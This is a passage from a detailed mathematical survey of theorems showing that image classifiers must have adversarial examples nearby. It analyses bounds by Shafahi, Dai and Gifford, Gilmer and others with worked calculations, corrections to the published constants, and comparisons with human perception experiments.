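The printed version, with 2π (about 6.28) as the coefficient in the exponent, is false for large n. Ismailov, Kanel-Belov and Ivlev (2023), in *Dimension-free estimates on distances between subsets of volume ε*, show how far apart two sets in the cube can be. Their result implies, by arithmetic, that no coefficient above 6 can hold for every n.

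Two simple classifiers, each of which cuts the cube in half, show how close the corrected limit is to the truth. One is the one-pixel classifier, and the other labels an image "light" if the average of all its values exceeds 1/2. The table gives the calculated share of either half that no perturbation of the given L2 size can move across the cut. The last column is the limit for large n.

| L2 size | Most that the theorem allows | One-pixel classifier | Average-brightness classifier |
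|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| 0.25 | 53.1% | 50.0% | 38.6% |
| 0.5 | 21.0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0% | 0.05% |

The bound is almost exact for small perturbations because no set with half the cube's volume has a smaller border than a straight cut parallel to a face. Hadwiger proved this in 1972, as Glaudo (2023) recounts in *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube*. Glaudo also proved that for other volumes, the comparison with Gaussian noise always underestimates the border, even as n goes to infinity. For perturbations of L2 size 1, the average-brightness classifier is the safer of the two, but far fewer of its images are safe than the theorem allows.

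### From volume to a class of images

Let R be the region that the classifier labels as class c, and suppose R fills at most half of the cube. An image of class c is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and it is more than ε from every point outside R. The set of safe images has volume at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Now let U be the highest value of the class's probability density. The probability of drawing an image from any set is at most U times the set's volume. So with probability at least

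1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

an image drawn from class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε.

The theorem needs the word "misclassified" because the classifier need not put images of class c into R. The theorem uses the corrupted-instance definition, which counts any label other than c as a success for the attacker, so it also covers perfect classifiers. For a perfect classifier, though, it shows only that the true classes lie close together, because an altered image with a new label has actually changed class, like the handwritten 4 that became a 9.

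Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over half of the cube. The density there is 2, so U = 2. At ε = 1 the probability is at least 1 − 2 × 0.0432/6.283, or 98.6%, for every n. The printed exponent would give 99.9%. The number of pixels matters only when we compare ε with the size of the cube or with a change per value, as in these calculated figures.

| Image | Diagonal of the cube | L2 size 1, in grey levels per value | Guaranteed share if ε equals one grey level in every value |
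|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 28 | 9.1 | 21.7% |
| 32 by 32, colour | 55 | 4.6 | 41.4% |
| 224 by 224, colour | 388 | 0.66 | 99.99% |

The last column uses Φ directly because the simplified formula is too loose for small ε. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of mean squared error. If the error is γ, then ε² = nγ and the exponent becomes −πnγ. For fixed γ and U, the probability therefore approaches 1 as n grows. High dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable in the sense that the tolerable change per value goes to zero, although the L2 size does not.

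### How much concentration the bound tolerates

U is at least 1, and equals 1 only for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. A class spread evenly over a set of volume v has U = 1/v. The guarantee is informative only when U is below 2πε exp(πε²). This threshold is 145 at ε = 1, 3.6 million at ε = 2 and about 10^138 at ε = 10. Shafahi and colleagues use ε = 10 in their illustrations, which corresponds to 6.6 grey levels per value in a 224 by 224 colour image.

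U can be far larger than 10^138. If every value in a class of 28 by 28 images varies over only half of its range, the class fills 2^−784 of the cube, so U is at least 2^784, or about 10^236. At that minimum, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches 13.1, which is 119 grey levels per value when spread evenly over the image (calculated here). Volume estimates by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues imply that U grows even faster with n for the real image classes they measured at 48 by 48 pixels and above.

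Shafahi and colleagues also ask when at least one image of a class must be vulnerable. If the points within ε of the images that the class can produce fill more than half of the cube, some of those points must lie outside the class's decision region, which fills less than half. This happens when the images themselves fill at least ½ exp(−πε²) of the cube, which works out to about 10^−137 at ε = 10. Shafahi and colleagues point out that at ε = √n, for large n, any class that contains a cube with sides of about 0.043 is large enough. But a perturbation of size √n can turn any image into any other, so the conclusion is trivial there, and they caution that ε need not be small.

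A region that fills more than half of the cube can also contain many vulnerable images. If one label takes up 90% of the cube and its images are spread evenly over that region, the general inequality still implies that at least 88% of them are vulnerable at ε = 1 (arithmetic). This result depends on the other labels together keeping a reasonable share of the volume.

### The choice of norm

The same argument gives different guarantees for other measures of perturbation size. The table shows the size at which it guarantees that at least 99% of a class with U = 2 is vulnerable or misclassified (all figures are calculated).

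| Measure | 28 by 28, grey | 32 by 32, colour | 224 by 224, colour | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | √n |
| L1 | 29 | 57 | 399 | n |
| L0 | 69 | 136 | 950 | n |
| L-infinity | none below 1 | none below 1 | none below 1 | 1 |

The L1 result follows from the L2 result, because the L1 size of a perturbation is at most √n times its L2 size. Ismailov and colleagues found the best possible constant for L1 distance when n is large. Two sets of equal volume are farthest apart when one contains the darkest images and the other the brightest, measured by total brightness. The Gaussian method overestimates this distance by 38% (arithmetic).

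The Gaussian argument fails for sparse changes, since a perturbation with a tiny L2 size may still alter every value. Shafahi and colleagues instead adapt a proof by Michel Talagrand. For each image, they count how many values must change to reach a set A. Altering one value changes this count by at most 1. Induction on the dimension then shows that, for any positive t, the average of exp(t × count) over the cube is at most exp(nt²/4)/vol(A). Since exp(t × count) exceeds exp(tk) for every image with a count above k, such images make up at most exp(nt²/4 − tk)/vol(A) of the cube. This bound is smallest at t = 2k/n, where it equals exp(−k²/n)/vol(A).

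With A as everything outside the decision region, and hence a volume of at least 1/2, an image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example with at most k changed values with probability at least

1 − 2U exp(−k²/n).

The required number of changes grows in proportion to √n, so it falls as a share of the image's values, from 8.8% in the smallest format to 0.6% in the largest. No theorem for all classifiers can guarantee slower growth, because a classifier that thresholds average brightness also requires a number of changes proportional to √n. The total brightness of a random image typically differs from n/2 by √(n/12), which is 112 for a 224 by 224 colour image, and changing one value alters the total by at most 1 (arithmetic). Moving a typical image across the threshold therefore takes about 100 changes.

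Many experiments measure changes in L-infinity, where the geometry of the cube helps the attacker least. The largest single change never exceeds the L2 size, so the L2 theorem still holds with the same ε. But an L-infinity size of 1 allows every possible change, and at realistic sizes the guarantee covers few images. With U = 2 and a change of up to 8 grey levels in every value, it covers 6.3% of them (arithmetic).

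The one-pixel classifier shows that this weakness is real. Changing the other values does not affect its label, so the attacker gains nothing from being able to alter them. The only vulnerable images are those whose deciding value lies within 8 levels of the threshold. They make up 6.3% of each half, which matches the guarantee. A similar classifier on the unit sphere would be fragile, because a typical coordinate there is only about 1/√n from zero. Shafahi and colleagues accordingly find much stronger L-infinity guarantees on the sphere.

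Smaller decision regions strengthen the L-infinity guarantee somewhat. If a label's region fills 1/1,000 of the cube and its images are spread evenly over it, the unsimplified inequality implies that at least 23% of them are vulnerable to changes of 8 grey levels. The same calculation gives at least 99.999% for L2 changes of size 1.

### Reaching a chosen label

An attacker may want a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus. The theorem above only covers moving an image out of its region, and the target region may be much too small to apply it directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument by first expanding the target region until it fills half of the cube. They assume that every decision region has volume at least V₀, where V₀ does not depend on n. Their proof uses the slightly weaker bound α(ε) ≤ exp(−πε²).

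1. Choose a distance ε₀ so that α(ε₀) is less than V₀. Any distance above √(ln(1/V₀)/π) will do.
2. Expand the target region by ε₀. Suppose that at least half of the cube remains uncovered, and expand this remainder by ε₀ as well. By the definition of α, the expanded remainder misses less than V₀ of the cube. But it can't contain any point of the target region, whose volume is at least V₀. This is a contradiction, so the expanded target region covers more than half of the cube.
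3. Expand by a further ε. At most exp(−πε²) of the cube is now out of reach.
4. Multiply by U, the highest density of the source class.

With probability at least 1 − U exp(−πε²), an image of the source class therefore either already has the target label or can be given it by a perturbation of L2 size ε + ε₀.

The extra distance ε₀ depends only weakly on the volume. It is 0.86 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube, 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth (arithmetic). Some dependence is unavoidable. Ismailov and colleagues show that two sets with the same small volume can be separated by a distance that grows with √(ln(1/volume)) but not with n.

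Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the extra distortion as asymptotically negligible. This is true of the ratio between the mean squared errors if the untargeted error γ stays fixed while n grows, because the ratio is then (1 + ε₀/√(nγ))², which approaches 1. However, the extra L2 distortion stays at ε₀.

The ratio can also approach its limit slowly. For regions of at least a tenth of the cube and an untargeted error of one grey level per value, it is 77 for 28 by 28 grey images, 24 for 32 by 32 colour images and 2.4 for 224 by 224 colour images (arithmetic).

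### Do all decision regions keep a minimum volume?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that m regions have an average volume of 1/m. They also argue that an accurate classifier must assign a substantial part of the cube to each class if the number of classes stays fixed and no class is rare or degenerate. The average is correct, but it sets no minimum for the smallest region. The appeal to accuracy has the same weakness as Dube's, because accuracy on real images is little evidence of how a classifier labels the rest of the cube. For example, a classifier could label every photograph of a pumpkin seed correctly without using that label anywhere else.

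Sensible labels can also have regions of vanishing volume. Call an image "dark" if its average value is below 0.5, "light" from 0.5 to 0.6, and "very light" above 0.6. Many photographs of snow would be very light. But nearly all random images have averages close to 0.5, so the "very light" region fills only about 10^−22 of the cube for 28 by 28 grey images and less than 10^−80 for 32 by 32 colour images.

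For a random dark image, the L2 distance to "light" is typically about 0.2 at every resolution. The distance to "very light" is at least 0.1√n, which is 2.8 in the 28 by 28 format and 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The targeted mean squared error never falls below 0.01, equivalent to 25.5 grey levels per value, while the untargeted error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the ratio of targeted to untargeted error grows without limit as n increases. All figures in this example are calculated.

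The proof does not need a fixed minimum volume. The ratio still approaches 1 if the regions shrink more slowly than exponentially as n grows (arithmetic). One could test for larger regions by giving a network images of random static and counting how often it assigns each label. If a label never appeared in a million such images, its region would very probably fill less than 3 millionths of the cube, but the test could not distinguish a volume of one ten-millionth from one of 10^−80.

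### Measured costs of a chosen label

The same study measured how large the changes to an image must be for targeted attacks to succeed, using three collections of images, each reduced to several resolutions. VegSeed contains photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, Food-30 contains 30 kinds of food, and ResynthDB contains pictures from 10 AI image generators, labelled by generator. For each collection and resolution, the researchers attacked the most robust of their 16 models and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table gives the targeted error divided by the untargeted error, both averaged over targets and for the hardest target. The rows for extra L2 size give the difference between the targeted and untargeted L2 sizes, calculated from the average results.

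| Dataset and quantity | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average ratio | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| VegSeed, extra L2 size | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Food-30, average ratio | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| Food-30, extra L2 size | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
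| ResynthDB, average ratio | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |
| ResynthDB, extra L2 size | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Choosing the label does not require a much larger perturbation in any of these cases. An average ratio of 4 means that the L2 size only doubles. The ratios fall with resolution for VegSeed and Food-30, apart from small rises at the last step, but for ResynthDB they end slightly higher than they began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregularities to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations are extremely small at high resolution. Changes of model may also be a cause, since the most robust model for ResynthDB is a different network at 400 by 400 pixels than at 256 by 256, and different again at the two lower resolutions.

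Food-30 allows the cleanest comparison because the same kind of network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, is the most robust at every resolution. As resolution increases, its average ratio falls steadily, as expected from the theorem, but its extra L2 size nearly doubles, whereas the theorem's extra L2 size is constant. If the 30 labels shared the cube equally, that constant would work out to 1.04, about a third of the 3.2 measured at the highest resolution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose guarantee is vacuous for classes as concentrated as these. The falling ratio doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation either, since the ratio can fall just because the untargeted L2 size grows faster than the extra size.

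## Volume bounds for digital images, and the effect of bit depth

The continuous bounds assume that an attacker can use every point of the cube, including points that no file can store. Dai and Gifford proved bounds for the pixel grid, where the size of a class is the number of images in it instead of its volume. The full proofs are in their 2021 preprint, and the conference version is *Fundamental Limits on the Robustness of Image Classifiers* (Dai and Gifford, 2023).

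### Counting images that differ in one value

The network described earlier, in which a line joins any two images that differ in exactly one value, is a Hamming graph. One step can change a value to any other level, so an 8-bit grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 × 255 = 199,920 neighbours.

With one bit per value, every pixel is black or white, and a theorem by Lawrence Harper identifies the sets of images that grow least when their neighbours are added. *Percolation on Finite Graphs* (2026) states the theorem using a list that orders images from fewest white pixels to most, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. For three pixels, with 1 for white, the list is 000, 001, 010, 100, 011, 101, 110, 111. For any N, the first N images on the list have as few neighbours outside the set as any N images can have.

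For example, there are 512 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. Exactly half of them, 1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 = 256, have at most four white pixels. Suppose one classifier labels these images "dark", and another uses only the colour of the top-left pixel. The table shows how many of the 256 images in a class keep their label whichever pixels an attacker changes.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Safe images, "dark" class | Safe images, one-pixel classifier |
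|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 (51%) | 0 |
| 2 | 46 (18%) | 0 |
| 3 | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |

Harper's theorem implies that no other class of 256 images has more safe images in any row. Smaller classes have a smaller proportion of safe images. For example, the class of images with at most three white pixels has 130 members, and only 46 of them (35%) are safe against one change.

With more than two levels, the best sets are harder to find. We can build one family of candidates by calling some of the levels "light". If a share p of the levels is light, the number of light values in a random image follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each candidate set contains the images with at most r light values, and changing k values expands it to the images with at most r + k. Harper proved in 1999 that no set grows by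 less than the smallest growth this binomial formula gives for any p between 0 and 1. Barber and Erde (2017) point out in *Isoperimetry in integer lattices* that the best sets of different sizes don't fit inside one another, so no single list of images works as it does for black and white.

### The proof by contradiction

For p of at least 1, the L^p size of a perturbation is the pth root of the sum of its changes, each raised to the power p. Take any class that contains at most half of the images on the grid. Dai and Gifford prove that, for every positive c, fewer than a fraction 2exp(−2c²) of its images resist all perturbations of L^p size

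(2 + c√n)^(1/max(p,1)).

Such a class is called "interesting" because a class with more than half of all images would contain a lot of random static.

1. Let C be the class and let k be 2 + c√n, rounded down. Let S be the images in C that no k changes can move out of C.
2. Expanding S by k changes produces only images in C. The expanded set is therefore no larger than C, and contains at most half of the grid.
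3. Let U(r) be the probability that a binomial variable is at most r. By Harper's inequality, if S makes up a share U(r) of the grid, the expanded set makes up at least U(r + k), for the least favourable p.
4. A binomial variable rarely falls far below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a shortfall of t or more to exp(−2t²/n). If r + k is the median, which lies within 1 of the mean, then U(r) is less than 2exp(−2c²) times U(r + k).
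5. This ratio only gets smaller as r decreases, so the limit also holds for classes with less than half of the images.
6. Suppose S made up 2exp(−2c²) of C or more. The expanded set would then be larger than C, which contradicts step 2.

The preprint has a factor of 2 in the last step where the argument needs 1/2, but the theorem is correct. The results for the other measures follow from the conversion described earlier, since the sum of the pth powers of the changes is at most the number of changed values.

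For 99% of a class, c is 1.63. The table gives the perturbation sizes at which at least 99% of any class that occupies at most half of the grid is vulnerable (all figures are calculated).

| Image | Changed values | Share of all values | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 48 | 6.1% | 6.9 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 92 | 3.0% | 9.6 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 634 | 0.42% | 25.2 |

The counts are about a third lower than those from the Talagrand method that Shafahi and colleagues used for the cube. Dai and Gifford also apply their argument to whole pixels, which gives 367 of the 50,176 pixels for the largest format. By comparison, two random 8-bit images of that format differ in 99.6% of their values, and the L2 distance between them is typically about 159 (calculated here).

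The ratio of the required L2 size to the distance between random images falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). Halving this ratio takes 16 times as many values, or four times the side length.

### Classifiers that come close to the limit

The average-brightness classifier discussed earlier rules out any universal bound that grows more slowly than √n changes. Dai and Gifford use it for the same purpose and prove that at least a fraction 1 − 4c of its dark images resist c√n − 2 changes. In the 224 by 224 colour format, at least half of the dark images therefore resist 46 changes. Under a normal approximation, half resist 75 changes, and 99% are vulnerable at about 290 (arithmetic).

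*Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) gives a similar result for black-and-white images. For images with n pixels, there is a two-label classifier, based on a weighted sum of the pixels, that resists √n/8 changes on average, or 3.5 for 28 by 28 images. The paper also shows that individual images can be much more robust, since a ten-label classifier can have, in every class, at least one 28 by 28 image that resists more than 150 changes. This is consistent with a limit of 48 changes for 99% of a class, because the other 1% can include a few very robust images.

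A different classifier is more robust than average brightness when we measure robustness by the number of values changed. It counts a value as light if it is 128 or more, and labels the image by whether more than half of its values are light. Making 99% of a class vulnerable then takes about 500 changes in the largest format. Applying a normal approximation directly to Harper's inequality gives the same figure as the limit for any class. Most of the gap between 500 and 634 therefore comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes the formula simpler but less precise.

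For L1 size, average brightness is the best possible rule. Barber and Erde report a theorem by Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader on grids where each step changes one value by one level. The sets that grow least on such a grid include the set of all images whose total brightness is below a limit, which is the "dark" class. So in the 224 by 224 colour format, an L1 size of about 290, instead of 634, is enough to make 99% of any class vulnerable (arithmetic).

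### Why finer levels reduce robustness

The limit on the number of changed values doesn't depend on bit depth, because even with one bit, a single change can take a value from one end of its range to the other. The limit on L2 size does depend on bit depth, because finer grey levels allow the same total change to be spread over more values, which makes its L2 size smaller. Raising one value from 0 to 1, the only increase possible with one bit per value, has an L2 size of 1. With eight bits, raising 255 values by one grey level each adds the same total brightness, but its L2 size is √255/255, or about 0.063.

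The brightness classifier shows how much this helps an attacker. A random image misses the threshold by 0.23√n on average, which is about 89 in the 224 by 224 colour format. If values are continuous, the smallest change that closes this gap moves every value by 89/150,528, or 0.15 grey levels. Its L2 size is 0.23.

An 8-bit file can't store a change of 0.15 levels, so the attacker must instead change about 15% of the values by one level each. These roughly 22,800 changes have a combined L2 size of √22,800/255, or 0.59. The next table repeats the calculation for other formats, including a 12-megapixel photograph.

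| Image | Average gap in total brightness | L2 size, continuous values | L2 size, 8-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 6.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 32 by 32, colour | 12.8 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 89 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 by 3,000, colour | 1,382 | 0.23 | 2.3 |

With continuous values, the size of the perturbation an attacker needs is the same at every resolution. On the 8-bit grid, it is about 0.03n^(1/4) for an image with n values, when n is above about 3,500. In smaller images, the attacker has to change values by at least one level on average, so rounding to whole levels adds little to the perturbation.

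The grid can therefore protect more images than the continuous theorem allows. Suppose an attacker can change a 224 by 224 colour image by an L2 distance of at most 0.1. That is enough to change 650 values by one level each, which changes the total brightness by only 2.5. About 98% of dark images are farther than that from the threshold and so are protected, whereas the limit for continuous values is 80%. The one-pixel classifier, which almost reaches the continuous limit, still protects only 80% of its images on the grid (arithmetic).

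### The bit-depth theorem

Dai and Gifford therefore add an allowance for the grid to the continuous bound. For p of at least 2, and again for any class with at most half of the images, they prove that fewer than a fraction 2exp(−c²/2) resist all perturbations of L^p size

(c + 2√n/2^b)^(2/p).

The proof moves from the grid into the cube and back.

1. Divide the cube into equal small boxes, one for each digital image, so that every image lies in its own box. Each side of a box has length 1/2^b, so no two points in a box are more than √n/2^b apart.
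2. Give every point in a box the label of its digital image. Each class then fills the same share of the cube as it does of the grid.
3. Start from a random image of the class and jump to a random point in its box. This covers a distance of at most √n/2^b.
4. Apply the continuous bound. With probability above 1 − 2exp(−c²/2), a point with another label lies within distance c.
5. Move from that point to the digital image in its box, which is again at most √n/2^b away.

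The three distances add up to c + 2√n/2^b. For higher p, the theorem uses the fact that no change exceeds 1, as before.

For 99% of a class, c is 3.26. For 224 by 224 colour images at 8 bits, the grid allowance is 3.03, so an L2 size of 6.3 is enough, compared with 25.2 from counting changed values. The next table gives calculated L2 sizes for the same format at other bit depths. The second and third columns apply to 99% of any class that contains at most half of the grid, and the last two describe the brightness classifier.

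| Bits per value | Limit from counting changed values | Limit from the bit-depth theorem | Brightness classifier, 99% of dark images | Brightness classifier, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 391 | 22.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 51.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 25.2 | 6.3 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

At one bit, counting changed values gives a nearly exact limit, but the bit-depth theorem is useless because its bound of 391 is longer than the diagonal of the cube. At 8 bits, the theorem's bound is much tighter, but it is still about six times the L2 perturbation size that the brightness classifier can withstand.

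Part of this gap comes from the proof. Dai and Gifford quote an isoperimetric inequality for the cube that contains a factor of √(2π), but they drop this factor in the next step. Keeping it reduces the distance in step 4 from 3.26 to 1.03, the figure found earlier for continuous values, and reduces the total from 6.3 to 4.1. The best possible limit for this format at 8 bits therefore lies between 1.07 and 4.1 (arithmetic).

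The allowance for the grid may also grow too fast with resolution. It is proportional to √n, while the change needed to fool the brightness classifier grows only as n^(1/4). At 8 bits, counting changed values again gives the better limit for colour images larger than about 14,900 by 14,900 pixels (arithmetic). Dai and Gifford leave open whether a better proof could reduce the allowance's growth to n^(1/4).

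Their guarantee for the brightness classifier is loose in the other direction. For half of the dark images at 8 bits, it covers only L2 sizes up to 0.027, because it assumes that the attacker needs few changes, each of one level. This bound can be improved. Any nonzero change to a pixel value is at least 1/255, so its square is at least 1/255 of the change, and the squared L2 size is at least 1/255 of the L1 size. Half of the dark images resist an L1 size of 46.5 by Dai and Gifford's theorem, so they resist an L2 size of √(46.5/255), or 0.43. A normal approximation gives 0.55. The robustness of this classifier falls with the square root of the number of levels, more slowly than the published guarantee does.

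### A person as the classifier

The theorems hold for every way of dividing the grid into classes, so Dai and Gifford apply them to people. They imagine a person in a room with a monitor who gives each new image one label or none. A computer stores each answer and repeats it if the image comes up again, so every image has exactly one outcome and the procedure counts as a classifier.

Dai and Gifford then assume that at least half of all images get no label, which is plausible because nearly all images look like static. The labelled images together form a class containing at most half of the grid, so by the theorem a small perturbation can turn most of them into unlabelled images. Dai and Gifford interpret this to mean that tiny fluctuations carry the "meaning" of most meaningful images.

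They connect this to line drawings. For example, they draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and the parachute is recognisable in both. The pixel count fits this reading, since the limit of 367 pixels for a 224 by 224 image is enough to draw a one-pixel-wide outline of a circle 117 pixels across, about half the width of the image.

The L2 limits fit less well. Changing all three values of 367 pixels from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of √(3 × 367) ≈ 33. A full-contrast line with an L2 size of 6.3 can be only 13 pixels long. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings can have a large L2 size, and they leave open what the L2 bound means for people.

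The theorem guarantees that an attacker can remove the label from most labelled images, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can add a label to static, as in the parachute example. Adding a label is harder because the labelled images may be extremely rare. If they made up 1 in 10^1000 of the grid, the same counting argument would guarantee only that half of all images are within about 13,200 changed values of a labelled one, or 9% of the image (arithmetic).

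### Which labelled images does the theorem describe?

"Most labelled images" are images with as much noise as a person can tolerate, rather than ordinary photographs or drawings, because the noisy images outnumber all the others. For a clean photograph with no values near 0 or 255, the images whose values all lie within 20 levels of the photograph's outnumber those within 10 levels by a factor of about 10^43,700 (arithmetic).

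People can still recognise such noisy images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimate that random changes up to an L2 size of 30 don't affect what people recognise in a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise of up to 20 levels per value in an image of this size works out to an L2 size of about 18.

The theorem therefore mostly describes barely recognisable images, where it is less surprising that a small, well-chosen change can change the label. A person's answers for such images also depend on attention and guesswork, and the computer in the imagined room stores each guess as the image's permanent label. Two images that differ in one value may then have different labels for no visual reason, and this qualifies as a successful perturbation under the theorem.

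Gaziv and colleagues tested whether small perturbations can change what people see in photographs. They showed each image for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. They found the perturbations using networks trained on deliberately perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. At an L2 size of 30, about 90% of the answers did not match the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

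An L2 size of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two photographs in ImageNet. But it is equivalent to changing every value by nearly 20 grey levels, and it is almost five times the limit from the bit-depth theorem. The experiment supports Dai and Gifford's view that people are sensitive to some fairly small changes. It doesn't confirm that the theorem explains this sensitivity, because photographs are a negligible share of the labelled images and nothing about them follows from the theorem.

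Gaziv and colleagues also started from random static, and participants chose the intended animal 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence that a small change can give static a meaning, because participants had to choose an animal even if they saw none. The researchers report that the images made from static were often unconvincing for some categories.

### When a changed label is not an error

If a person's label defines the true label, that person has no error region. When someone draws a parachute on a photograph and the person's label changes to "parachute", the new label is correct, although the other two definitions still count the altered image as an adversarial example.

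A network that gives every image the label that the person would give would have the same classes as the person, so most of its labelled images would also be close to a change of label, as the theorem requires, even though it would never make a mistake. The theorem therefore limits how far labels can remain constant, but not how closely a network can agree with people. Dai and Gifford similarly argue that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to the small changes that people respond to, and suggest that developers might train systems on such changes explicitly.

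Because the theorem applies equally to people and networks, it also can't explain why perturbations that people barely notice fool ordinary networks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the explanation in the images that people and networks would each label with confidence. They started from random static and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. By a measure based on how evenly variation is distributed across dimensions, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, while natural images of a class varied in only about 10.

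Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently label vast numbers of images that mean nothing to people, and that these images bring every class close to every other. Their measurements show that these images vary in almost every direction, but not how much of the grid they fill. A set can vary in every dimension and still fill a negligible share of the grid, as in the earlier example of a class whose values each vary over half their range.

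## From a small error rate to errors near most inputs

The bounds so far count any change of label as a success for the attacker. Other results, which count only mistakes, prove that even a small error region of a classifier lies close to most inputs if the inputs are spread widely enough in many dimensions.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied a dataset in which each input is a random point on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The true label is the sphere the point lies on. A perturbation that keeps the point on its sphere cannot change the true label, so if it changes a correct prediction, the new prediction is wrong.

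A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere. A search for mistakes then started from random points and moved in small steps along the sphere, each time in the direction that most increased the network's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). On the inner sphere, the search reached a mistake at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from its starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search may miss the nearest mistake, so the true average could be smaller. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes, which doesn't prove that there were none.

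A simpler network shows how mistakes can be so rare and yet so close. After a rotation of the axes, it labels a point "inner" if

a₁z₁² + … + aₙzₙ² < 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the a's are learned coefficients. The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, it became perfect. With a million training points, most of its coefficients fell outside the range (325 of 500 according to the text, 394 according to a figure caption), but it still made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere.

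Suppose that 250 coefficients equal 0.4 and the other 250 equal 1.2, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.8, well below 1. The network mislabels fewer than 1 in 10^12 such points. But turning a typical point by 15 degrees towards the second group of axes raises the sum to 1, so the nearest error is about 0.26 away (arithmetic).

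Training can even make a perfect network worse. Gilmer and colleagues started from correct coefficients and continued training, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

### How far a small error region reaches

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, for any classifier on this dataset with a given error rate on that sphere. The distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area starts at a height of 0.98 above the centre. In 500 dimensions, it starts at 0.10 because nearly all of the area lies close to the equator.

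The average distance follows from the distribution of heights. In many dimensions, the height of a random point is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n. Let z be the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate, so that z = 2.33 for 1%. The cap starts at height z/√n, and the average distance to it is about

(zΦ(z) + φ(z))/√n,

where φ is the normal density. For small error rates this is nearly z/√n, the formula in the paper. The paper's sketch of the proof multiplies the distance by √2, but its plotted curve correctly omits this factor.

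With an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error is therefore at most about 2.33/√n, or 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Scaling the sphere to radius √(n/12), which matches the spread of random images in the unit cube, would make the limit 0.67 for every n.

To compare real networks with this limit, the researchers trained 60 of them, using three designs, five training-set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The designs ranged from the simple ellipsoid network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, but the measured distances were close to the largest possible for the measured error rates. So on this dataset, making the networks much more robust would require making them more accurate.

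### Flipping bits

Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for random strings of n bits, which we can read as black-and-white images with n pixels. If a classifier mislabels 1% of all these images, Harper's theorem, described in the previous section, limits how far most images can be from a mislabelled one.

1. When expanded by any number of flips, the error region grows to at least the size that an equally large set of the darkest images would reach.
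2. The number of white pixels in a random image has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The darkest 1% of images therefore have at most about n/2 − 2.33 × √n/2, or n/2 − 1.16√n, white pixels.
3. Expanding this set by 1.16√n flips adds every image with up to n/2 white pixels, which is half of all images.
4. Another 1.16√n flips extend the set to 99% of all images.

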